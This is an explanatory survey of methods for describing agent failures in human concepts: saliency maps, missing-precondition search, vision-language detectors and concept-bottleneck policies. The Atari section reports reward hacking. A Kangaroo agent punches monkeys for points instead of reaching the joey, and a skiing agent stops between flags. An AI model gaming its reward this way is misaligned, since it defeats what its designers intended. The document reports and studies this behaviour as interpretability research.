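# Describing agent failures in human concepts when the input is pixels or text

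## What a failure description needs when the input is pixels or text

A failure description states, in words a person can check, the conditions under which an agent fails or the error it makes. An agent, such as a robot arm, a game-playing program or a language model that edits code, repeatedly receives an observation and responds with an action. A success rate measures how often an agent fails, but it gives an engineer little idea of where to expect the next failure or what to repair. Failure descriptions are easy to write when the agent's inputs are named quantities such as distances and speeds. Many agents now receive camera images or text instead, so someone has to supply the words and work out when they apply.

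### One failure, told twice

A robot arm is instructed to pick up a bowl and place it on a plate, but its gripper closes too early and misses the bowl. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use a failure of this kind as their running example in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. If a simulator logged named quantities, the record of this failure would show that the gripper was 6 cm from the bowl when it was commanded to close. After seeing a few such logs, a person can write a rule, for instance that the arm fails when it closes the gripper more than 3 cm from the bowl. The rule applies to other bowls and tables, and an engineer can act on it.

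OpenVLA, an openly available robot controller, works from one camera image and a written instruction. *OpenVLA* (2024) gives the image size as 224 × 224 pixels, which with three colour channels makes 150,528 numbers. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes how the network condenses these into 256 vectors, one for each patch of the image, and produces a seven-number movement command. A failure described only by the image input is a long list of brightness values, none of which stands for a bowl, the gripper or the gap between them.

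One could still fit a rule to the list, for example, that the arm fails when the red value in row 120, column 88 exceeds 140. Perhaps that pixel showed the rim of the bowl in the recorded runs, but it would show the table if the camera moved a little. Even if the rule matched every recorded failure, a person might still not know what to look for in the next scene. More generally, as Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) state in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, many concepts may map to the same set of pixels, and a change in pixels does not guarantee a change in any concept.

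Failures in text can be hard to describe even though words, unlike pixels, already have meanings. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) reports that the runs of coding agents often span 20 to over 100 steps and average more than 5,000 characters per step, most of it tool output. Its guideline for annotators gives an example in which the agent misreads a request for a bug fix as a request for a new function, and everything it does afterwards serves the wrong goal. The error is in the relation between the request and the plan, so no single token (the word or piece of a word that a language model reads as one unit) contains it. The word "function", for example, also appears in good runs.

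### The terms

*Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) follows the usual formulation, in which an agent in state *s* at time *t* chooses an action *a* according to its policy π(*a*|*s*), which gives each action a probability. The environment then moves to a new state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of observations and actions in it is a trajectory.

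These policies are neural networks. An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer produces for an input, and at first sight it is no more readable than the pixels. Ahmed and colleagues explain that no single coordinate has a meaning a person can name, because the network represents more quantities than the layer has coordinates and spreads each quantity over several coordinates. Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to get around this.

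A concept is a property that a person can name and check, such as "the bowl is grasped". Some concepts hold at a single moment, but *State2Explanation* (2023) points out that others, such as "rotate wrist", only make sense over a series of states and actions. The vocabulary is the set of concepts we can use to describe failures. A concept detector is a classifier that decides, from raw input or from activations, whether a concept is present.

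### Three claims a description may make

A description can state when failures occur, what the agent did wrong, or what inside the agent caused the error. These claims are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

To find out when an agent fails, researchers vary the conditions and count the failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that collects cloth in a basket and whose success rate collapses once the basket has moved. The success rate doesn't show whether the robot dropped the cloth or reached for the wrong object, so the paper separately records whether an error was a wrong target or order of steps, or a badly executed movement.

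Saying what the agent did wrong means picking one step out of many. Wang and colleagues call a step a decisive error if replacing it with some other step, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. They checked this on 30 of their 102 annotated failures by correcting the step and letting the agent carry on, and all 30 runs then succeeded. The error may come long before anyone could notice it. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed coding runs. Half of the agents had made their decisive error by step 7, but outward evidence of it typically appeared around step 16. A description of the moment when a run visibly breaks down may therefore miss the mistake.

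Claims about inner causes are the hardest to support. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. Four robot policies in simulation still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Simple classifiers trained on the activations could recover the newly named object with high accuracy, so the information was present in the network but mostly failed to steer the arm. "It picks up the old object" describes the behaviour correctly, but an onlooker would probably also conclude, wrongly, that the policy did not register the new instruction. The same problem arises with the bowl, because nobody can tell from the video alone whether a policy misjudged the bowl's position or issued the closing command too soon.

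### Five parts

Any method for describing failures needs a vocabulary of concepts, detectors for those concepts, a rule that links them to failure, a test on new cases, and a reader.

Someone has to choose the vocabulary. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni et al., 2020) describes a "vocabulary mismatch" between the user and the system, and asks the user for the concepts. For the Atari platform game Montezuma's Revenge, these might be standing on a ladder, holding the key or being next to the skull. The user can supply examples of situations where each concept does and does not hold, from which a classifier learns to detect it. The rule then combines concepts, as in "the gripper closes while it is not near the bowl".

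The test on new cases guards against chance matches. Fifty concepts form 1,225 pairs, and if there are only a few dozen failures, some pairs will fit them by accident. Ahmed and colleagues fix their list of concepts before they examine any activations. They accept a name only if it holds on episodes that were not used to choose it, which for OpenVLA include eight unseen starting states and one unseen task.

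The reader of a failure description is a person, or a model standing in for one, who must anticipate when the agent will fail. Even a rule that passes every statistical test is useless to a reader who cannot tell whether its condition holds in a new scene.

### What an imperfect detector does to a good rule

Precision and recall measure how well a rule describes failures. Precision is the share of cases matching the rule that are failures, and recall is the share of all failures that match the rule. Suppose a robot runs 1,000 episodes and fails in 200. A rule matches 100 episodes, and 80 of those are failures. Its precision is 80/100, or 80%, and its recall is 80/200, or 40%. The robot fails in only 20% of episodes overall, so failure is four times as common when the rule matches, which makes the rule useful as a warning.

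These figures apply when we know for certain whether the rule is true. With pixels or text, a detector has to judge that. Suppose it catches 90% of the episodes in which the rule is true and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Episodes | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule true, detector fires | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Rule false, detector fires | 45 | 6 | 39 |
| All flagged episodes | 135 | 78 | 57 |
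| Episodes not flagged | 865 | 122 | 743 |

Precision falls to 78/135, or 58%, while recall barely changes, from 40% to 39%. The detector is right in 945 of 1,000 episodes, so its accuracy alone would not reveal the drop in precision. Precision falls because the rule is false in 900 episodes, where even a small error rate yields many false alarms. The drop is larger for rarer conditions. If the rule were true in only 20 episodes, 16 of them failures, the same detector would lower precision from 80% to about 35%.

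The calculation assumes that, within each group, the detector errs as often on episodes that fail as on episodes that succeed. Real detectors may well break this assumption. For example, an arm that blocks the camera's view could confuse both the detector and the policy. Precision would be 53% if all 45 false alarms fell on successes and 87% if they all fell on failures. The higher figure would make the rule look better than it is, because the description would get credit for an effect of the blocked view.

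Many methods produce a graded alarm score, which researchers often evaluate with the AUROC, the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random success, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. If the output of the rule in the example is treated as a score of one or zero, its AUROC is 0.69 with perfect detection and 0.66 with the imperfect detector, a difference that barely reflects the loss in precision. AUROC also doesn't measure whether a written description of the failure is correct. On a robot policy called π0.5 in simulation, the monitor of Ahmed and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.991, but its written diagnosis named the correct category for about a third of the failures.

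### Why pictures were not enough

Around 2019 and 2020, several groups tried to explain the failures of game-playing agents with pictures, which seemed to avoid the need for a vocabulary. One kind of picture was the saliency map, often called an attention map. In a common version, the researcher blurs a small region of the image and measures how much the network's output changes. With *I* for the image, Φ(*I*, *i*, *j*) for the image blurred around pixel (*i*, *j*), and π_u for the values from which the network computes its choice of action, the score of a pixel is

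S(*i*, *j*) = ½ ‖π_u(*I*) − π_u(Φ(*I*, *i*, *j*))‖².

A high score means that the output depends on that region, and "the agent attends to the ball" is shorthand for this.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared such maps with the gaze of expert human players, as predicted by a model trained on eye-tracking data. For each of five Atari games, they took 100 frames from just before the agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's map resembled human gaze less in these frames than in ordinary play, and they read this as bad perception. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the resemblance grew, which they read as a bad policy. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the agent picked out the ghost much as a person would but still ran into it. They found both problems in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle.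 In some frames the agent's map left out the ball, while in others the map centred on the ball but the agent missed it, even though it was still within reach.

So a map can help to separate two broad kinds of error, but it doesn't show when the agent misses. That might depend on the ball's speed or angle, or on how far the paddle has to travel, and a highlighted patch leaves the viewer to guess which. These guesses often went unchecked. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps and found further experimental evidence for only three. In their own tests on Breakout, the maps highlighted the area around a gap in the wall of bricks, which fitted the popular idea that the agent aims for such tunnels, but the highlighting did not follow the gap when they mirrored the wall. In Amidar, a maze game, they altered the displayed score. The agent's play worsened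 to varying degrees, while the highlighting on the score stayed much the same. They concluded that saliency maps are a tool for exploration and should not count as explanations, and Guo and colleagues accept this limit. Sreedharan and colleagues, who tested concept explanations against saliency maps with users, also doubt that highlighting clarifies why an action failed.

Where attention peaks is also a poor guide to success in newer robot policies. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured where the attention weights inside two policies peak during long simulated tasks. OpenVLA's peak fell on the robot or a task object in 96% of steps, and it completed 58% of the tasks. π0.5's peak fell there in only 63% of steps, but it completed 93.5% of the tasks. The two networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that attending to the robot or task objects lowers success.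 *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) puts human gaze to a different use, as a training signal for robot policies.

The other kind of picture was an image generated to reveal failures. Rupprecht and colleagues trained an image generator on 10,000 frames of an agent's play, then searched for images to which the agent assigned extreme values, such as a low expected return for every action. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they searched for images in which the agent rated a given action highly. Images with little oxygen left came up for every action, although surfacing was the only sensible one. Further runs confirmed that the agent died mostly of suffocation. They also trained a driving agent among careful pedestrians. The images for which it expected a low return contained cars and traffic lights but no imminent collision with a person. When the researchers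 moved the agent to streets with distracted pedestrians, it ran people over.

Both findings revealed real weaknesses, and both depended on a person who looked at the samples and supplied the words "low oxygen" or "pedestrian". The driving case was even harder for the viewer, who had to notice that something was missing. The search also used the agent's own value estimates, so a danger that the agent failed to rate as bad could show up only by being absent from the samples.

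The later *StressDream* (2026) starts from a text description of a failure event and steers a video world model, a network that predicts future camera images from a robot's actions, towards scenes in which that event happens. Such scenes may not reliably show when a policy fails. Zhang and colleagues ran the same robot policies in seven world models and in ordinary simulators, and chose pairs of nearby conditions between which the true success rate dropped. On the two-armed tasks of the RoboTwin simulator, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the size of the drop.

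## Explaining a failed action by a missing precondition

Saliency maps and generated images leave viewers to describe a failure themselves, but a system can also start with a set of human-supplied descriptions and search for one that fits. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) does this for robot controllers ranging from hand-written rules to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. People supply predicates, which are yes-or-no properties of a state, and the system combines them into a logical formula describing the states in which the controller takes a given action. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends this approach to teams of agents. If a user asks why agents 2 and 4 don't complete task C when only task A is done, the system compares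 that situation with those in which they did complete C, and might answer that task B may have to be done first.

Hayes and Shah's formulas describe when a controller acts but, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, not why. Their own method explains why a particular action fails in a particular state. It borrows the term "precondition" from automated planning, meaning a fact that must hold for an action to work.

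### From an alternative plan to a missing concept

The agent first presents a plan, and the user responds with a different one, called the foil. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to reach a key, and its plan includes jumping over a skull. A user might ask why it doesn't just walk left.

The system then runs the foil in the agent's own model of the game, such as a simulator or a neural network. Given a state *s* and an action *a*, the model returns either the next state or ⊥, a symbol for failure. In the Montezuma experiments, an action failed if the character died or the move had no effect. The first action that leads to ⊥ is the failing action, and the state just before it is the failing state. If every action works but the foil misses the goal, the system adds a final action that is valid only in goal states, so the foil still ends in a failed action.

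Let prec(*a*) be the set of concepts that action *a* requires, and C(*s*) the set of concepts present in state *s*. If *a* fails in *s*, an explanation is any concept in prec(*a*) that is not in C(*s*). In the example, the missing concept is "no skull on the left". The system gives only one missing concept even if there are several, because research on how people explain things to each other supports short, selective answers.

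Detectors supply C(*s*), but nobody has written down prec(*a*) in the user's words, so the system has to work it out by trial.

### The search

1. List as candidates all the concepts that are absent from the failing state. The vocabulary contains the negation of every concept, so "no skull on the left" can be a candidate.
2. Draw nearby states by taking random walks of limited length from states in the plan or the foil.
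3. Try the failing action in each of these states. If it works, strike out every candidate that is absent there. If it fails, move on.
4. Stop when no candidates are left or when the sampling budget runs out, and return a survivor.

An action cannot require something that was missing when the action worked. Suppose the sampler finds three states in which the character can walk left.

| State where walking left works | No skull on the left | On the top platform | Ladder on the right | Holding the key |
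|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |

All four concepts are absent from the failing state. If the user's vocabulary contains the first three, state 1 rules out none of them, state 2 rules out the top platform, and state 3 rules out the ladder. Only "no skull on the left" remains, so the system's explanation is that walking left failed because there was a skull on the left.

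Now suppose the user never thought of the skull, and the candidates are the top platform, the ladder and the key. State 1 rules out the key, and states 2 and 3 rule out the others as before. No candidates are left, so the vocabulary doesn't contain the missing precondition. This test gives only a yes or no answer, whereas the completeness scores of other methods measure how far a vocabulary suffices. The system can then ask the user for more concepts. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest showing a saliency map at this point, to point the user to a part of the screen that might need a name, and then testing the new concept like any other.

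The search can also return an empty set when the right words are there. If climbing requires a ladder or a rope, it works with either one alone, so the search eliminates both. Adding "on a ladder or a rope" as a single concept fixes this, but each added combination is another candidate that may survive by chance. A concept unrelated to the action but present in 95% of nearby states has about an 8% chance of surviving 50 independent trials. Even a correct survivor is only a necessary condition. Walking left may still fail when there is no skull, for example because of a wall.

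### When the foil works but costs more

When a foil reaches the goal but costs more than the agent's plan, the system looks for concepts that put a lower limit on the cost of each of the foil's steps. In the modified game, the agent's plan costs 20, and the user may suggest attacking the skull instead of jumping over it. The explanation is that attacking costs at least 500 when a skull is on the left. The search begins with one concept per step and allows more until the lower limits add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan.

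The system estimates each limit as the lowest cost among the sampled states that contain the concepts. If the sampler misses a state with a lower cost, a limit such as "at least 500" will be too high.

### Allowing for noisy detectors

Strict elimination is fragile because a single missed detection is enough to eliminate the true precondition. Suppose a detector misses a concept in 1% of the states where it is present, and its errors are independent. If that concept is the true precondition, the detector has a 63% chance of missing it at least once over 100 states in which the action works. Sreedharan and colleagues encountered this problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where missed detections eliminated correct preconditions and left the set empty. An empty set can therefore result from a bad detector as well as from a concept missing from the vocabulary.

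Their second version keeps a probability for each candidate. The probability rises when the detector finds the candidate in a state where the action works and falls when the detector does not find it there. The search drops a candidate only when its probability falls below a cutoff, which they set at 0.01. The size of each decrease depends on the detector's error rates, so one "absent" result from an unreliable detector need not eliminate a candidate.

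How much a candidate gains depends on how common the concept is. Let *q* be the share of all nearby states that contain it. If the action requires the concept, a perfect detector will find it in every state where the action works. If the action doesn't require it, the method assumes that the concept turns up in those states as often as anywhere else, which is a share *q* of the time. Starting from even odds, after *n* independent states in which the action works and the concept is present, the confidence that the concept is a precondition is

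1 / (1 + *q*ⁿ).

If a concept is present in 20% of states, confidence that an action needs it rises to 0.83 after it is found in one state where the action works, and to 0.9997 after five. For a concept present in 99.95% of states, confidence is only 0.51 after a hundred. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rarest of the original concepts was present in 0.05% of sampled states, so its negation was present in 99.95%. For three of the four foils in the tests, the right answer was a negation, such as "not on the rope". One of these earned a confidence of only 0.511, because finding a nearly universal concept in the states where an action works is very weak evidence that the action needs it. The appendix gives an average of 0.504 for the three, which is inconsistent with 0.511 being the lowest value, but both figures are close to even odds. The fourth answer, "clear below the crab", reached 0.86.

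The search still picked the right concept with a confidence of 0.511, because it had eliminated all the others after about 100 samples. Eliminating the others does not raise the confidence in the remaining concept, and it shouldn't, because the true precondition may be missing from the vocabulary. But this makes it hard to choose a minimum confidence for showing an explanation to a user, since a threshold of 0.6 would have withheld correct answers here.

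Sreedharan and colleagues checked the assumption about unrelated concepts in the puzzle game Sokoban, where the two frequencies differed by at most 0.018. The corresponding assumption for costs was less accurate, with differences of up to 0.11. The researchers also treated concepts as independent, although they noticed that many of the concepts players supplied overlapped or described the same thing.

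### Tests in two games

For Montezuma's Revenge, the detectors took the game's memory as input, not its pixels. The researchers defined ten concepts for each of two screens and wrote scripts that used the memory values to label about 600 positive examples of each concept and twice as many negative ones. The detectors averaged 99.72% accuracy. The search found the expected precondition for all four foils within its budget of 500 steps.

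These results provide little evidence about images. The researchers also designed the vocabulary to cover the failures in question, so the search was never tested with a needed word missing. A third of the examples behind the accuracy figure were positive, but some concepts are so rare in play that false alarms could outnumber real detections.

The Sokoban tests are closer to the problem of describing failures from pixels. The player pushes a box to a target, and the researchers added a switch in one version and cells from which pushing has a higher cost in another. Thirteen graduate students played the game and described concepts they thought relevant to particular actions. They produced 25 distinct concepts for the switch version, of which the researchers used 18, and 38 for the other, of which they used 32. The researchers wrote a script to find examples of each concept, then trained image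 classifiers that averaged 99.46% accuracy in the switch version and 99.34% in the other. The search found the expected explanation in both versions, with average confidence above 0.99 in the cost tests. So concepts that players describe in their own words can be enough, at least in a small grid world where a programmer can write a script to detect each one.

### What the user studies measured

In the first user study, participants saw two explanations of why a foil was worse and chose the more useful one. For failed actions, one explanation named the missing concept and the other showed only the failing action and the state. Nineteen of 20 participants chose the one that named the concept. For costly foils, one explanation tied the costs to concepts and the other listed the exact cost of each step. In the main results, 16 of 20 choices were for the explanation that used concepts. Participants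 rated the completeness of the explanation they chose at 3.5 out of 5 for failed actions and 3.2 for costly foils.

The reported p-values are 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.03. A two-sided binomial test against an even split gives about 0.00004 for 19 of 20, which is larger than the reported value but still leaves no real doubt about the preference. The cost result is less certain because the appendix puts it at 14 of 20, for which the same test gives 0.12, compared with 0.012 for 16 of 20.

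The second study tested whether explanations help people play. Participants had to solve a version of Sokoban in which pushing the box fails while the switch is off. Whenever they tried an invalid action, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group saw the missing precondition, and the other saw a saliency map, made from a trained agent, that highlighted a region including the switch. Sreedharan and colleagues collected 60 responses and discarded 12 from people who didn't report looking at the explanation.

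| | Concept explanations | Saliency maps | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 25 | |
| Average time (seconds) | 43.8 ± 12.6 | 134.2 ± 61.7 | 0.021 |
| Average steps | 35.9 ± 9.7 | 52.6 ± 11.1 | 0.038 |

The concept group was about three times as fast, but times in the saliency group varied widely. The margin of ±61.7 seconds is a 95% interval, which implies a standard deviation of about 150 seconds. A spread that large would be impossible if everyone had finished within the three minutes the instructions allowed, so some players must have taken far longer, and a few of them may account for much of the gap. The difference in steps is smaller. The exclusions could also affect the comparison if people ignored one kind of explanation more often than the other.

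The study measured how quickly people learn a rule of the game, so a sentence that states the rule has an obvious advantage over a highlighted patch. Participants did not have to predict what a learned policy would do. "Pushing fails while the switch is off" is true for every player, human or machine, but an agent that always turns on the switch first will never fail in this way. Predicting an agent's failures also requires knowing how often it reaches the box with the switch off and pushes anyway.

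Sreedharan and colleagues assume in their explanations that the agent reasons correctly with its model of the task. They recognise that if it doesn't, a correct explanation of the rules may lead people to trust the agent more than they should.

### What the method requires

The search has to try the same action from many nearby states, which is easy in a simulator. The Montezuma experiments used 4,000 episodes just to estimate how common each concept was. With a physical robot, someone would have to put the bowl back after every attempt. Each concept also needs labelled examples, including around 200 positive ones on average in Sokoban. Since this is a lot to ask of one user, Sreedharan and colleagues propose shared collections of concepts for each domain, or ready-made object detectors for everyday scenes.

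The experiments also used deterministic dynamics, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The researchers argue that the method extends to random environments if the system simulates the foil several times and explains the worst or the likeliest run. This determines which failure to explain, but random outcomes also complicate the search for a missing precondition. A gripper that closes 4 cm from the bowl may usually miss and occasionally catch the rim. After one such success, strict elimination would reject "within 3 cm of the bowl" as a precondition, although the distance explains most of the failures. The probabilistic version could accommodate the success only by treating it as a detector error. Because no condition is strictly necessary for success in such cases, the explanation needs to be a rule with a measured precision and recall.

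### Vision-language models as detectors

A vision-language model might remove the need for labelled examples, because it can be shown an image and asked whether the bowl is in the gripper. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese et al., 2025) tested this by having such models check each action's preconditions beforehand and its effects afterwards, while a conventional planner chose the actions. In a world of coloured blocks, the stronger models were almost perfect on relations such as "left of" and "on", and the systems solved 46% of tasks. In simulated households, even the strongest models stayed below 90% accuracy on "next to", "open" and "reachable", and the systems solved only 5%. One episode can require up to 120 such judgements. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all 120 right would be 30% at 99% accuracy per judgement and 0.2% at 95%. The tests covered open models and, for reference,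 closed ones up to GPT-5.2, so newer models may do better.

Wrong readings of preconditions caused most of the failures that Merler and colleagues inspected. An explanation based on such readings would give a false reason when the detector wrongly reports a precondition as absent, and would miss the true reason when it wrongly reports one as present.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that answers questions like "why can't you open the microwave?" by looking up the unmet precondition in a hand-written list. If the user objects that the microwave is open, the system corrects its record of the scene. In 11 test scenes, each run three times, the system identified the right precondition in 78.8% of cases. Many of the errors came from odd object names. For example,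 the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under an IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes mistook it for a bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the figure to 92.4%. The researchers have not yet tested whether users find the answers helpful.

Other systems try to supply preconditions that nobody has written down. Ahmad, Ismail and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models*, gave GPT-4o camera images, a list of known conditions and a scene graph, which is a record of the objects and their spatial relations. When a block sat in the hole meant for a peg, the model proposed "hole not occupied" as a missing precondition of placing the peg. It identified the cause correctly in all 16 recorded failure cases, each repeated ten times. Success was still 95% without any images, so much of the conversion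 from pixels to concepts had already happened when the scene graph was built. The model proposes preconditions from general knowledge and, unlike the search of Sreedharan and colleagues, doesn't check them against states in which the action worked.

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) restores that check and adds concepts automatically when the vocabulary is insufficient. It starts with no concepts and has a robot try its skills. Suppose stacking succeeds once and fails once, but the current concepts predict success both times. The system shows both cases to a vision-language model and asks for a new concept that distinguishes them. The system keeps it only if the concept helps separate successes from failures across all attempts so far. The concepts now come from a model instead of the user, so the user may not share them.

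Yang and colleagues still assume that outcomes are deterministic and that the robot can observe whether each attempt succeeded. Outside a simulator, a person or program has to judge success, often from video. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 detectors based on vision-language models on 2,197 robot attempts. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5, and most models trained specifically to spot robot failures did worse than general-purpose ones. Such errors would particularly harm a search by elimination, because if a failed attempt is mistaken for a success, the search can rule out the precondition whose absence caused the failure.

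## Policies built to decide through named concepts

A missing-precondition explanation uses the user's concepts, but the agent's decisions may not depend on them. Some researchers therefore build the concepts into the agent's network by adding a concept bottleneck, a layer in which each unit holds the score of one named concept. The rest of the network decides using only these scores.

### The network and its training

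Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its current form, although versions for recognising faces and animals date back to 2009. The concept part of the network, *g*, turns an input *x* into a list of concept scores, *c* = *g*(*x*), and the decision part, *f*, turns those scores into an output, *y* = *f*(*c*). In one of their two applications, *g* scores ten clinical features of a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and *f* grades the severity of arthritis. To convert an ordinary network, they resize one layer to one unit per concept and train each unit to match its concept.

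Every training example needs an input, the correct output and a correct label for each concept. Let L_Y be the penalty for a wrong output and L_C the penalty for a wrong concept score. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training:

- Independent training fits *g* to the concept labels and, separately, fits *f* to the correct labels. The two parts meet only when the network is in use.
- Sequential training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to the scores that *g* produces, mistakes included.
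- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising, over all examples *i* and concepts *j*,

Σᵢ [ L_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(*g*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ), *c*ᵢⱼ) ].

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to the concepts. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches an ordinary network whose middle layer has no fixed meaning. A very large λ gives the same result as sequential training.

Scores can be soft (graded, such as a probability of 0.7 that there is a bone spur) or hard (rounded to 0 or 1). Soft scores give *f* more information, but some of it may be unrelated to the concept's name, a problem known as leakage.

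An intervention sets a score by hand and recomputes the output. In the X-ray task, replacing two of the ten scores with the correct values cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Independently trained networks improved the most when all ten were replaced, since their decision part had learned from correct labels. In a joint network with λ = 0.01, inserting the correct values made the grades slightly worse. Its scores had drifted from the concepts they were named after, so changing a score no longer amounted to changing the named concept.

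Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not the world. Setting "bone spur" to zero shows how the network would grade the knee if it had found no spur, but not how removing a spur would affect the patient.

### Misread concepts and wrong decisions

With correct concept labels, an engineer can trace an error to one part of the network. Either *g* misread a concept, or *f* made a wrong decision from concepts that *g* had read correctly. Take an invented car controller with three concepts: pedestrian ahead (P), red light (R) and green light (G). The car brakes when

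B = 2P + 3R − 3G − 1

is above zero. It fails to brake for a pedestrian on two occasions.

| | Dusk, crossing without lights | Daylight, pedestrian still crossing on green |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | P = 1, R = 0, G = 0 | P = 1, R = 0, G = 1 |
| Scores from *g* | P = 0.1, R = 0, G = 0 | P = 0.98, R = 0, G = 0.99 |
| B from these scores | −0.8 | −2.01 |
| B from the correct labels | 1 | −2 |
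| After the intervention | the car brakes | the car still doesn't brake |

At dusk, supplying the correct labels makes the car brake, so the fault is in how the policy detects "pedestrian ahead". The engineer should collect more images of pedestrians in poor light. Supplying the correct labels at the green light changes almost nothing, so that fault is in the decision rule. Setting G to 0 while leaving P at 1 raises B to 1, which suggests the description "it doesn't brake for a pedestrian when the light is green". More images of pedestrians would not fix this unless they included people crossing on green.

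Both faults can occur at once. If the pedestrian at dusk crosses on green, the car fails to brake both before and after the correction, even though *g* also misread the pedestrian. The engineer therefore has to compare the scores with the labels as well as run the intervention. The test also depends on the vocabulary. This controller has no concept for a fallen tree, so *f* would receive the same scores as for an empty road, and the missing concept would look like a wrong decision.

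### An agent that reads objects, then relations

A knee X-ray is a single picture, but an agent usually has to act on how things stand to one another, such as the distance from the gripper to the bowl. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add a second layer of concepts for this purpose. Their Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents work in stages:

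1. An object detector lists the objects in the last few frames with their properties, such as type, position, size and colour.
2. Fixed functions compute relations from these properties, for example the vertical distance between two objects or an object's speed. A person can add or remove functions.
3. A decision tree, which is a series of threshold questions, chooses the action from the relations.

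Because trees are hard to train by trial and error, the researchers first train a small neural network on the relations and then fit a tree to imitate it. The tree can be easy to read. In one state of a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is over 15 pixels.

The researchers trained agents on nine Atari games, including Pong, in which a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle. Ordinary deep agents beat the opponent easily, and importance maps, a kind of saliency map, highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player. But the decision tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with the height of the opponent's, and the ball hardly affected its decisions.

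An agent that copies the opponent will usually be in the right place, because the game's program makes the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may even be the more reliable guide.

To check this reading, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The concept agents and the deep agents both fell to the level of random play. Hiding the opponent also produces images the agents never saw in training, which could explain some of the drop. In another version of the game, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, and they cite both versions as evidence against the importance maps. A useful failure description would be "it misses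 the ball when the opponent's paddle isn't level with the ball". No test in the original game would have produced this description, because the opponent's paddle is rarely out of line with the ball there.

People found the fault in the decision rule by reading the tree. Replacing scores with correct labels would not have helped either, since the agent already had every position right. They could then test whether deep agents, which have no readable rule, had the same fault.

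Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining fixed the problem. The new agent could play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent. In Pong, the change had no measurable drawback.

| Average score | Concept agent | Concept agent after human guidance | Ordinary deep agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
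| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 3,035 |

Guidance here means deleting concepts that a person considers irrelevant and, in some games, adding rewards. In Boxing, however, the score fell by more than a quarter after the researchers removed, among other things, the objects' past positions. The table may understate how much the bottleneck lowers scores compared with deep agents. The researchers' own deep agent scored 13,297 in Kangaroo, instead of 790, when they used an older version of the games and capped rewards during training, as is usual. They did not run the concept agents in that setting.

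A readable rule can also expose an agent that earns points without pursuing the game's goal. In Kangaroo, the mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the lowest floor earns more points. The agent's decision tree showed that it had learned to punch monkeys instead of climbing. An extra reward for progress towards the joey, written in the same concepts, led the agent to complete the level. A reward written in named concepts can still be flawed. In the skiing game, a first attempt to reward the skier for staying near the flags produced an agent that stopped between them.

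All these agents got their objects from the game's memory, so the step from pixels to concepts was nearly perfect. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a weaker detector by dropping 5% of objects and shifting positions by about 3 pixels. Agents learned about as well as they did without these errors in every game except Kangaroo. But this test used the neural network instead of the readable tree, so we don't know how well the tree performs with a noisy detector.

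### Teaching the agent which concepts to look at

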